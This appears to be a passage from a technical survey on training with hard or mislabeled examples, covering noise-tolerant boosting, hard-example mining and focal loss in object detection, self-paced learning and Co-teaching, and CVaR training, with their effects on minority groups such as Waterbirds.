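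The theorem also relies on base classifiers with graded outputs, while AdaBoost's base classifiers often output only +1 or −1. Long and Servedio tested the binary case in an experiment with 21 features, each of which is a base classifier. In a quarter of the examples (the large-margin ones), all 21 features match the true label. In another quarter (the pullers), only the first 11 match. In the remaining half (the penalizers), 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 match. A simple majority vote of the features always gives the true label. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, and 27% for MadaBoost.

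Freund repeated the experiment and compared the predictions with the true labels. AdaBoost got 24.3% of the training examples wrong and LogitBoost 22.6%. He found from LogitBoost's votes that it handled the large-margin examples and pullers well but was more or less guessing on the penalizers. Guessing gets about half of the penalizers wrong, or a quarter of the data, which accounts for most of the error. He points out that this is underfitting. The boosted classifier fails to learn the training set's simple rule, whereas the usual worry is that it will memorize wrong labels.

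### Boosters that tolerate noise

A convex loss never lowers an example's weight as the vote on it gets worse, so one remedy is a non-convex loss. Freund's Boost-by-Majority, which predates AdaBoost, fixes the number of rounds in advance. In later rounds it gives little weight to examples so badly misclassified that the remaining rounds are unlikely to correct them. BrownBoost, from 2001, does the same but also adapts to the accuracy of its learners, as AdaBoost does. The user sets a target training error, and with a target of zero BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

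RobustBoost, the algorithm in Freund's 2009 paper, has a bell-shaped weight function,

$$w(m,t)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(m-\mu(t))^2}{2\sigma(t)^2}\Big),$$

where $m$ is an example's margin and $t$ runs from 0 to 1 during training. The weight is greatest at the margin $\mu(t)$ and falls off on both sides, so examples that are very wrong count as little as those that are very right. Freund reports these errors, measured against the true labels:

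| Data | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio's 21 features, 10% noise | 24.3% | 22.6% | 0.9% |
| Sum of five random numbers, 10% noise | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| Sum of five random numbers, 20% noise | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

In the second task, the label depends on whether the first five of 20 random numbers add up to at least 2.5, and each learner compares one number with a threshold. RobustBoost's 0.9% error comes from a version that aims for a margin of at least 0.2 on each example. With a margin goal of zero, its error was 5.5%. On the task with 21 features, RobustBoost gives the large-margin examples almost no weight after 100 rounds, whether their labels are right or wrong, so the mislabeled ones no longer distort the vote. All of these data are artificial, and Freund asks for tests on real data.

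Ignoring badly misclassified examples can remove minority-group examples as well as label noise. On Waterbirds, an ensemble that relied on the background would badly misclassify waterbirds on land, and a rule like RobustBoost's could drop them along with the mislabeled landbirds. SPLBoost, which combines boosting with self-paced learning, also limits the influence of high-loss examples. This is sensible when most of those examples are noise, but a bad choice when many of them belong to a minority group.

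Long and Servedio describe another kind of booster that tolerates noise without using a potential function. It builds a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can merge. Each weak classifier sends an example one way or the other, and the prediction depends on where the example ends up. At any noise rate $\eta$ below one half, such a booster can achieve accuracy on the true labels that is arbitrarily close to $1-\eta$, or higher. If the noise rate is below 25%, this is enough to classify all four examples in the construction correctly. The method splits the data into ever smaller parts, so it works best when there is plenty of data.

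### Is the linear vote to blame?

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) disputes the conclusion, which many researchers drew from Long and Servedio's paper, that convex losses were the problem. It points out that the theorem is about a combination of a loss, an algorithm and a type of model, and that most later papers left out the model, which here is a linear vote over fixed base classifiers. In the four-example dataset, a linear vote can't become more confident about the penalizers without also becoming more confident about the large-margin example or less confident about the puller. A model that could set its confidence separately for each point would choose 1.10 everywhere and classify every point correctly.

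To test this, Mansour and colleagues wrote ModaBoost, a boosting algorithm that follows the same general method as the convex boosters but can build several types of model. They trained it on Long and Servedio's noisy data with four different losses. When it built linear votes, it did no better than a coin flip once $\gamma$ was small enough. When it built decision trees or nearest-neighbor classifiers, it made the best possible predictions with every loss. The tree result is less impressive because all four examples are positive, so a tree with no branches can predict "positive" for everything. The nearest-neighbor result does not depend on this. Long and Servedio had already noted that their proof relies on the limits of linear votes.

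The more general argument concerns the leaves of a tree. If a fraction $p$ of the clean examples in a leaf are positive, symmetric noise changes the fraction to

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p,$$

which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. A leaf that is 80% positive, for example, becomes 74% positive at 10% noise, and its majority label stays the same. Mansour and colleagues conclude that the linear model was at fault in this particular case, though they stop short of blaming models in general. In their view the underlying problem is how researchers choose to parameterize a learning task, which includes the loss and the algorithm too.

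AdaBoost still performed badly with noisy labels in Dietterich's experiments, even though it boosted decision trees, because the leaves held too little data. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training set covers the whole domain, so each leaf reflects the true proportion of flipped labels. C4.5, which Dietterich used, keeps splitting until its leaves are pure or nearly so. A leaf that contains a single mislabeled example has no correctly labeled majority to outweigh it, and AdaBoost's extra weight on that example makes the tree more likely to create such a leaf.

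Noise can therefore harm boosting in two ways. A linear vote may be too rigid to fit the correctly labeled examples once some labels are wrong, and a flexible model may fit the wrong labels too. Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so they are less likely to fail in the first way, which the theorem describes. When a two-stage method such as *Just Train Twice* puts mislabeled examples in its error set and trains a large network on them with extra weight, the main risk is that the network will learn the wrong labels.

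## Hard-example mining in object detection

Researchers in object detection have trained on their models' mistakes since the 1990s, usually without the trouble that wrong labels cause in boosting. An object detector must locate every object of certain kinds in a picture. Most detectors classify many regions of the picture, each as a kind of object or as background. Nearly all the regions are background, and most of those, such as patches of sky, are easy to recognize.

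In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background examples per object for detectors that slide a window over the whole image. For detectors that first propose likely regions, it may still be 70 to 1. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 99% in each of 100,000 background regions, but only 10% in each of ten regions that contain objects. Each background region has a loss of only about 0.01, but together their losses add up to about 1,005, against 23 for the ten objects, so standard training would mostly make the detector slightly more confident about background it already classifies correctly.

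### Bootstrapping

Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, faced this problem with a detector that classified windows of 19 by 19 pixels. They had 1,067 faces, which they expanded to 4,150 with mirror images and slight rotations. Non-faces were harder to choose, because almost every window in every picture is one. They picked them with a loop that they called a "boot-strap" strategy:

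1. Start with a small set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on the current examples.
3. Run the detector on random images and collect the windows that it wrongly classifies as faces.
4. Add those windows to the training set as non-faces, and return to step 2.

The final training set contained 43,166 non-faces. On 23 test images with complex backgrounds, the detector found 79.9% of the 149 faces and raised five false alarms. Sung and Poggio did not compare the loop with choosing non-faces at random, but a related experiment suggests that the collected mistakes were valuable. Their detector measured how close a window was to six typical faces and six typical non-faces, with the non-faces derived from 6,189 false alarms of an earlier version. When they used twelve typical faces instead, the detector found 69.6% of the faces and raised 74 false alarms.

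Researchers now usually call this loop hard negative mining. For support vector machine classifiers, one version also drops easy examples from the training set and provably reaches the same solution as training on all the data. For other models there is no such proof, and Shrivastava and colleagues note that people usually ran the loop only once.

A single pass of the loop is much like *Just Train Twice*. The main difference is where the errors come from. Sung and Poggio's network made no errors on its training set but could still make them on new images. *Just Train Twice* takes errors from the identification model's own training data, so that model must still make some there. Bootstrapping also leaves most easy background out of the training set, whereas *Just Train Twice* keeps every easy example at its normal weight.

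### Online hard example mining

Bootstrapping is poorly suited to training neural networks. The network changes after every small batch of examples, over hundreds of thousands of steps, and pausing to search for errors would slow training a great deal. Fast R-CNN, a leading detector in 2015, therefore chose its training regions by rules of thumb. A quarter of the regions in each batch contained objects, and the rest were background regions that slightly overlapped an object, on the assumption that these were the confusing ones.

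Shrivastava and colleagues realized that a single image already contains thousands of regions, so the search can take place inside each batch. Their method, online hard example mining (OHEM), repeats these steps:

1. Take two images and compute visual features for each, which all the regions in that image share.
2. Run the rest of the network forward on all of the roughly 4,000 regions and compute each region's loss.
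3. In each image, pick the region with the highest loss and discard any lower-loss region that overlaps it heavily. Repeat with the remaining regions until 64 are left to train on.
4. Update the network on those 128 regions only.

Without the discarding in step 3, a single mistake could fill the batch, because overlapping regions tend to have similar losses.

OHEM gives equal weight to the roughly 3% of regions with the highest loss and none to the rest. Apart from the removal of duplicates, this is the CVaR rule applied within each image. If one kind of object is neglected in training, the loss on its regions rises until they enter the batch, so OHEM does not need to reserve a fixed share of the batch for objects. An error set fixed throughout the second stage cannot adjust in this way.

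The usual score for detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Shrivastava and colleagues report these averages over all object classes:

| Benchmark | Fast R-CNN | With OHEM |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, extra training data | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| MS COCO | 19.7 | 22.6 |

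Some of the gain comes from processing more regions. Training on 2,048 regions per batch, without selecting hard ones, raised the score on VOC 2007 to 68.7, which accounts for more than half of OHEM's improvement. OHEM scored higher with batches of 128 regions, but each training step took almost twice as long as in ordinary Fast R-CNN.

The gains were largest where the detector had been weakest. On VOC 2007, the three lowest-scoring classes (potted plants, bottles and chairs) improved by 6.5, 8.7 and 5.7 points, compared with 2.7 on average. Airplanes lost 3.4 points. Shrivastava and colleagues call it an open question why some classes benefit so much more than others. The pattern resembles a gain in worst-group accuracy, but these are labeled classes, and nobody had identified a misleading cue that made them hard.

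### Focal loss

OHEM ignores easy regions entirely. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every region and shrank the loss of the easy ones. If $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$ and the focal loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

With $\gamma=0$, focal loss is the same as cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues recommend $\gamma=2$, which multiplies the loss by 0.01 at $p=0.9$, by 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and by 0.81 at $p=0.1$. The factor never exceeds 1, so hard examples gain weight only relative to easy ones, and a single example can't dominate as it can under AdaBoost's exponential weights. In the example with 100,000 easy regions, the background's total loss falls from 1,005 to 0.1, while the ten objects' total loss is still about 19.

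Lin and colleagues tested focal loss on a detector that scores about 100,000 locations per image directly, without first proposing regions. On COCO, ordinary training reached an AP of 30.2. Giving objects more weight than background raised it to 31.1, and adding the focal factor raised it to 34.0. Class weights help less because they give a patch of sky the same weight as background that looks like an object. The score was lower at $\gamma=0.5$ (32.9) and at $\gamma=5$ (32.2), so the emphasis on hard examples can be too strong. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best version of OHEM scored 32.8.

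The exact formula matters little, since a loss with a different shape that also reduces the contribution of easy examples scored 33.9, almost the same as focal loss.

### Why mining works in detection

A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite and focuses on them. This is reasonable in detection for two reasons. People have drawn boxes around the objects, and a region's label depends on how much it overlaps a box, so a high loss usually indicates a real mistake by the detector. Researchers also know before training that easy background regions will vastly outnumber everything else.

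*Which Samples Should be Learned First* (2021) similarly concludes from earlier research that training should favor hard examples when there are too many easy ones, and easy examples when the labels are very noisy. Both problems can occur in the same dataset, as in Waterbirds, which has far more easy pictures than hard ones and some wrong labels.

Outliers also occur in detection. Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, examined a fully trained detector and found more very hard examples than moderately hard ones. They regard most of the very hard examples as outliers, because the trained detector still gets them wrong, and warn that forcing it to fit them could make it worse on the rest. Their loss divides each example's weight by the number of examples of similar difficulty, which greatly reduces the weight of easy background and slightly reduces that of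 the outliers. A detector trained with this loss scored 35.8 on COCO, compared with 35.6 for focal loss in the same setup. The small difference suggests that outliers do little harm on this benchmark.

### Where the hardest examples mislead

Face recognition needs more caution. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to map each face to a point, so that pictures of the same person land close together. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor picture, another picture of the same person (the positive), and a picture of somebody else (the negative). The loss is

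$$\max\big(0,\;d(\text{anchor},\text{positive})-d(\text{anchor},\text{negative})+0.2\big),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two points. Most triplets already have a loss of zero, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal.

Schroff and colleagues searched for hard triplets within batches of around 1,800 pictures, because mislabeled and poor-quality pictures would dominate the hardest triplets in the whole training set. Even within batches, the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, so that it mapped every face to the same point. This can happen because the loss is above 0.2 when a negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, and moving all faces to one point lowers it to exactly 0.2. They therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than 0.2. These triplets have a loss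 below 0.2, so a collapse would increase it. They gave this as practical advice and did not measure how much it improved accuracy.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, measured the harm directly. They studied Selective Backprop, a method for faster training that computes the loss of every example but updates the network mainly on those with high loss. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing some of the labels with random ones or some of the pictures with random noise. The table gives the lowest test error of each method, averaged over five runs:

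| Training data | Standard training | Selecting 50% | Selecting 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.28% | 4.26% | 4.39% |
| 25% random labels | 8.53% | 9.03% | 12.28% |
| 50% random labels | 13.27% | 14.66% | 33.73% |
| 25% noise pictures | 5.27% | 5.68% | 7.18% |
| 50% noise pictures | 6.72% | 8.47% | 17.92% |

On the unaltered data, selecting a third of the examples cut the number of training updates per example to a third with almost no loss of accuracy. With half of the labels randomized, the same selection more than doubled the error. Hu and colleagues found that corrupted examples were consistently overrepresented among those selected. A second method, which turns selection on only when selection is estimated to help, stayed close to standard training on the data with random labels but no longer saved any time.

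They also tried selecting the examples on which the network was least certain, whatever their label. A network may be confident about a clear picture of a frog mislabeled "truck", so this rule tends to skip it. The rule helped considerably with random labels, though it did worse than selection by loss when half of the pictures were noise. It would probably not help with spurious correlations, because a network that relies on the background may be just as confident that a gull in a forest is a landbird, and the rule would skip that picture too.

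Recent research on data selection has run into the same problem. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) applies loss-based selection to language-model training and traces it to hard-example mining in object detectors. It adds that losses are a poor measure of difficulty early in training, when the model is still close to random. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) added 20% symmetric label noise to CIFAR-100 and found that loss-driven methods kept choosing the same mislabeled images. Its own method scores images by their content before training and penalizes frequent reuse.

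Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, show that examples with similar losses midway through training can develop very differently, with some improving and others fluctuating or getting worse. Their method therefore tracks how each loss is changing as well as its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, it reached 49.1% accuracy using half of the data in each round, compared with 45.0% for training on all the data. They also describe RHO-LOSS, which subtracts the loss that an auxiliary model predicts will remain after training. This lowers the priority of mislabeled examples, but if the auxiliary model relied on the background, the subtraction would also lower the priority of the gull in the forest.

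### From focal loss to spurious correlations

*Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) adapts focal loss to spurious correlations and cites Lin and colleagues as its source. The citation documents the influence of hard-example mining on a group-robustness method.

Focal loss itself has a weakness here, because the weights come from the network in training. Once the network has memorized the 56 waterbirds on land and gives each correct label a probability of 95%, the focal factor at $\gamma=2$ is only 0.0025, even if the network still relies on the background for new pictures. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' method, SiH (short for "Signal is Harder"), takes the weights from a second classifier, which they deliberately make biased. Each example's weight is

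$$(1-p_b)^{0.7},$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the biased classifier gives to the correct label. An example with $p_b=0.05$ gets about eight times the weight of one with $p_b=0.95$, and keeps it for as long as the biased classifier fails on it.

To keep that classifier biased, SiH trains it with a loss that favors examples the classifier already gets right. Zhang and Sabuncu had developed this loss for training with noisy labels. SiH assumes that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the real task, so the biased classifier learns the attribute and fails on the minority groups. The classifier would normally fail on mislabeled examples too, so SiH would also upweight those.

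Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested SiH on handwritten digits whose color usually matches the digit (Colored MNIST) and on photographs whose type of distortion, such as fog, usually matches the class (Corrupted CIFAR-10). They varied the share of training examples that break the pattern. In the test sets, the color or distortion carries no information about the label, and the scores are average accuracy:

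| Share that breaks the pattern | Digits, standard training | Digits, SiH | Photographs, standard training | Photographs, SiH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 85.2% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 85.4% | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| 2% | 73.3% | 83.8% | 34.9% | 43.7% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 80.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The weighting formula accounts for part of the gain. Vandenhirtz and colleagues replaced it with the one from Learning from Failure and left the rest of SiH unchanged. With 0.5% of the digits breaking the pattern, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 64.2%. The complete Learning from Failure method did worse than SiH on the digits at every percentage tested, but better on the photographs when 5% or fewer broke the pattern.

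Standard training beat SiH by almost ten points on the digits when 20% of them had an unexpected color. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that color was probably no longer easier to learn than shape. In that case the "biased" classifier may learn to use shape too, and the digits it still misclassifies would be hard for other reasons, such as poor handwriting.

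## Self-paced learning and the preference for easy examples

Self-paced learning uses each training example's loss, as AdaBoost and hard-example mining do, but it trains on low-loss examples first and leaves high-loss ones for later. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) introduced it for models that must infer information missing from the training data, such as the location of a labeled animal in a photograph. Training alternates between guessing the missing information and updating the model, and bad early guesses can leave the model stuck in a poor solution.

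Curriculum learning, introduced the year before, had tackled this kind of problem by presenting easy examples first. But someone has to decide which examples are easy, and the order then stays fixed, as Jiang, Meng and colleagues note in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*. Kumar and his coauthors add that examples that are easy for a person may not be easy for the model, and they use the model's own loss to set the order.

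### The objective

Self-paced learning chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ and a weight $v_i$ for each example together:

$$\min_{\theta,\;v\in[0,1]^n}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,L_i(\theta)\;-\;\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss of example $i$. The number $\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is a threshold on the loss and has nothing to do with the upweight factor $\lambda$. (The original paper writes it as $1/K$ and adds a penalty on the parameters.)

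With the model fixed, each example contributes $v_i(L_i-\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}})$, so the best weight is 1 when the loss is below the threshold and 0 when it is above. With the weights fixed, the problem reduces to ordinary training on the selected examples. The algorithm alternates between these two steps and gradually raises the threshold. Kumar and colleagues started with a threshold that included more than half of the data and multiplied it by 1.3 each round until every example was included.

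Take five examples with two possible labels, the last of which the model gets badly wrong:

| Example | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Weight at $\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}=0.5$ | Weight at $\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}=0.65$ | Weight if errors count 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
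| 5 | 5% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

At a threshold of 0.5, including example 4 would raise the objective by 0.1, and including example 5 would raise it by 2.5, so the algorithm leaves both out. Example 4 is included after one increase of the threshold, and example 5 after seven, assuming its loss stays at 3.0. If example 5 is the gull in the forest and the other four lead the model to rely on the background, its loss will probably rise, delaying its inclusion further. In standard training, example 5 accounts for 71% of the total loss. Counting each error nineteen times raises that share to 98%, while self-paced learning initially reduces it to zero.

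Substituting the best weights into the objective turns it, apart from a constant, into

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(L_i(\theta),\,\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}\big).$$

For a fixed threshold $\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}$, self-paced learning therefore minimizes a loss that stops rising at that threshold. A capped loss is not convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it. Self-paced learning also chooses both the weights and the model to make the loss small, whereas in the game behind boosting an adversary picks the weights that make the learner's loss as large as possible.

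Self-paced learning did help avoid poor solutions. In an experiment on DNA sequences, the usual algorithm got stuck at a test error of 50% in 18 of 100 runs, while self-paced learning did so in one. On handwritten digits, it lowered the best test error for only one of four pairs of digits. None of this involved wrong labels. The original method uses all the data in its last rounds, so it postpones hard examples without permanently discarding any.

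### Low loss as evidence of a correct label

Researchers who work on label noise use the preference for easy examples to filter training data. Under their small-loss rule, they treat a low loss as evidence that a label is correct and train only on low-loss examples. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao et al., 2018) justifies this rule by the order in which neural networks learn. Even on noisy data, a network first learns the patterns in the correct labels and only later memorizes the wrong ones, so wrong labels tend to have higher losses early in training.

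Co-teaching trains two networks at once. For each small batch of examples:

1. Each network computes the loss of every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects a fraction $R$ of the batch, those with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected.

If a fraction $\tau$ of the labels is wrong, $R$ falls steadily from 1 to $1-\tau$ over the first ten passes through the data and then stays there. The original self-paced schedule does the reverse, starting with some of the data and ending with all of it. Co-teaching has to become more selective before the networks start memorizing wrong labels, and it never raises $R$ again to readmit high-loss examples.

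Step 3 includes the exchange because a network that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. Han and colleagues compare the one-network version with boosting, where a few badly chosen examples can also spoil the whole model.

Sun, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. "Self-paced" in the table means a single network that selects its own low-loss examples. Pair flips change a label only to that of one similar class. The figures are accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures, followed in brackets by the share of correct labels among the examples used for training:

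| Training data | Standard training | Self-paced | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | 48.5% (50%) | 70.9% (84%) | 73.5% (84%) |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair flips | 48.7% (55%) | 56.1% (68%) | 72.8% (79%) |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric noise | 21.0% (50%) | 36.2% (81%) | 38.1% (81%) |
| CIFAR-100, 45% pair flips | 29.6% (55%) | 28.6% (59%) | 30.4% (59%) |

The rule works well when the wrong labels are scattered at random. It works less well with pair flips, probably because the wrong labels then form a pattern that a network can learn almost as easily as the right one. On CIFAR-100 with pair flips, selection made the training data hardly any cleaner and barely changed accuracy.

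Small-loss methods were still competitive in 2025. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on seven medical datasets, and Co-teaching was one of the two best on average. On tissue images with half of the labels replaced, mostly by ones a classifier might plausibly confuse with the originals, it reached 86.5% accuracy, against 56.5% for standard training. However, Co-teaching requires the noise rate, which is rarely known in practice, and on datasets with real labeling errors the two best methods did not select examples. Self-paced weights also remain in use, as in *Self-Paced Learning for Images of Antinuclear Antibodies* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which gives more weight to the parts of a microscope image that the network is already confident about.

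Genuine errors were harder to handle in *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), a set of 502,310 product titles from an online marketplace, 15% of them listed in the wrong category. Standard training reached 63.7% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 63.3%, while a self-paced method that always skipped the highest-loss 15% of each batch reached 59.1%. With symmetric noise at the same rate, the self-paced method was slightly more accurate than standard training, at 72.6% against 72.0%.

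Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that many of the dropped titles came from rare categories and that the model needed them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the categories were just as unequal in the test with symmetric noise. The kind of error must matter too. For example, sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots, so the training data may contain few correctly labeled safety shoes. Those few then look like the mistakes, and a small-loss rule can throw them out.

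### SPLBoost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *SPLBoost*, put self-paced weights inside AdaBoost. AdaBoost trains each new learner with the weights $w_i=e^{-y_if(x_i)}$, where $f$ is the vote so far. SPLBoost replaces them with $v_iw_i$, and in its simplest version

$$v_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e^{-y_if(x_i)}<\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The exponential loss in this condition equals AdaBoost's weight. SPLBoost therefore weights an example as AdaBoost does until the weight reaches the threshold, and then sets it to zero. Suppose that every learner has a weighted error of 0.3 and misclassifies the same example. Before rescaling, AdaBoost raises the example's weight from 1 to 1.53, 2.33 and 3.56 over the first three mistakes, and to 69 after ten. With a threshold of 3, SPLBoost drops the example at the third mistake. It keeps updating $w_i$ after that,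 so the example can return if later learners classify it correctly.

A threshold this low can discard too many examples at the start. If the first learner has an error of 10%, each of its mistakes gets a loss of 3, so a threshold of 2 would discard all of them after one round. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues effectively turn the threshold off for the first three rounds, then use a value between 1 and 6 chosen by cross-validation.

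The SPLBoost experiments used 17 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels flipped. AdaBoost's test error rose sharply once some labels were wrong, and SPLBoost had lower test error than the other boosting methods on most datasets. The comparison somewhat favors SPLBoost, because four of the nine methods in the ranking were versions of it. It is also hard to tell from average error which examples SPLBoost discarded. In the ozone dataset, 97.1% of the examples belong to one class, so a classifier that ignored the other class would have an error of only about 3%.

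### Losing the minority examples

On Waterbirds, discarding high-loss examples can remove the pictures that upweighting is meant to help. Suppose a network relies entirely on the background, and someone who believes 5% of the labels are wrong drops the 5% of pictures with the highest loss. This removes all 240 pictures in the two minority groups, and the background then predicts the label perfectly in the remaining data. A real network's errors don't match the minority groups exactly, so in practice some of those pictures would remain.

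Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, measured the effect on groups in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They divided the data by label and gender and found that the smallest of the four groups had the highest loss throughout training. Then they flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing flips that would do the most damage, and trained one model on all the data and another only on the examples with the lowest losses.

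Dropping high-loss examples raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%. It also raised unfairness from 0.123 to 0.145, measured as the largest gap between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate among people with the same true label. That increase is no larger than the variation between runs of standard training, and on artificial data, dropping high-loss examples reduced the gap from 0.557 to 0.424. Wrong labels can also harm a group, so removing them may help the group more than losing some of its correct examples hurts it.

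The medical-image benchmark gives stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues gave wrong labels to about 20% of the training images in DermaMNIST, a seven-class set of skin-lesion photographs. Co-teaching kept almost every correctly labeled image of the most common class, but early in training it discarded every correctly labeled image in two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. The correctly labeled images in those classes had higher losses than most of the mislabeled images in the dataset. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for standard training.

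Another experiment suggests that rarity is a cause. On the tissue images, whose classes are similar in size, Co-teaching beat standard training in every class at 20% noise. Ma and colleagues then removed images until the largest class had a hundred times as many as the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy (87.6% against 82.5%), but did worse than standard training on the rare classes.

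One remedy is to compare losses only within each class, which *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) recommends because the losses of examples with different labels may not be comparable. This should protect rare classes but not the minority groups in Waterbirds, since each shares its label with a much larger group. If the network relies on the background, dropping the highest-loss 5% of waterbirds and of landbirds would again remove both minority groups entirely, 56 and 184 pictures respectively.

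Another remedy, used in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), is to treat a high loss as uncertain evidence of a wrong label, because a correctly labeled example may have a high loss too. Roh and colleagues instead limit the share of the selected data that each combination of label and gender can take up, and reweight the combinations during training. On COMPAS, this reduced the gap to 0.044, at an accuracy of 52.1%, but the method requires group labels.

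### A relative with the sign reversed

The method that Roh and colleagues used to drop examples minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the data with the lowest losses, whereas CVaR is the average over the fraction with the highest. Self-paced learning and *Just Train Twice* are opposites in much the same way, because *Just Train Twice* gives extra weight to the examples that self-paced learning would leave out. Self-paced learning is therefore related to the newer methods, although they do not derive directly from it.

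A preference for easy examples can still help in the first stage of a two-stage method. SiH, for instance, relies on it to keep its first classifier biased, so that the second classifier gives more weight to pictures like the gull in the forest.

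## Training for the worst-off fraction of the data

Training on conditional value at risk (CVaR) uses only the examples with the highest losses, which self-paced learning starts by setting aside. It is meant to protect small groups that nobody has labeled. It is also the closest mathematical link between boosting and robustness without group labels, because the boosting algorithm LPBoost solves the same problem.

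### A cap on every weight

A model's CVaR is the largest weighted loss that an adversary can produce by reweighting the data, with a cap on each weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$, and $\alpha$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The adversary maximizes the weighted loss by giving the largest allowed weight to the example with the highest loss, then to the next highest, until the total weight of 1 runs out. So if $\alpha n$ is a whole number, CVaR is the average loss of the $\alpha n$ worst examples.

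Five examples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.0 have an average loss of 0.84. At $\alpha=0.4$ the cap on each weight is 1/2, so the two highest losses share the weight equally and CVaR is 1.8. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is 1 and CVaR is 3.0, the single highest loss. At $\alpha=1$ every weight must be 1/5, and CVaR is the ordinary average.

CVaR can also be written with a threshold $\eta$ on the loss:

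$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\;\Big[\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big]$$

For a fixed threshold $\eta$, minimizing this objective is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $\max(\ell_i,\eta)$. Self-paced learning instead minimizes the sum of $\min(\ell_i,\lambda_{\mathrm{sp}})$, which bounds each example's contribution from above rather than below.

The cap protects unlabeled groups. Suppose a group has $n_g$ examples and makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The adversary can give each member a weight of $1/n_g$ and every other example zero, because $1/n_g$ is at most the cap of $1/(\alpha n)$. The weighted loss is then the group's average loss. Since the CVaR is the largest weighted loss the adversary can reach, no group of at least that size can have an average loss above it, whichever examples the group contains. On Waterbirds, an $\alpha$ of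 just under 1.2% would make this bound apply even to the 56 waterbirds on land.

### Fairness without demographic labels

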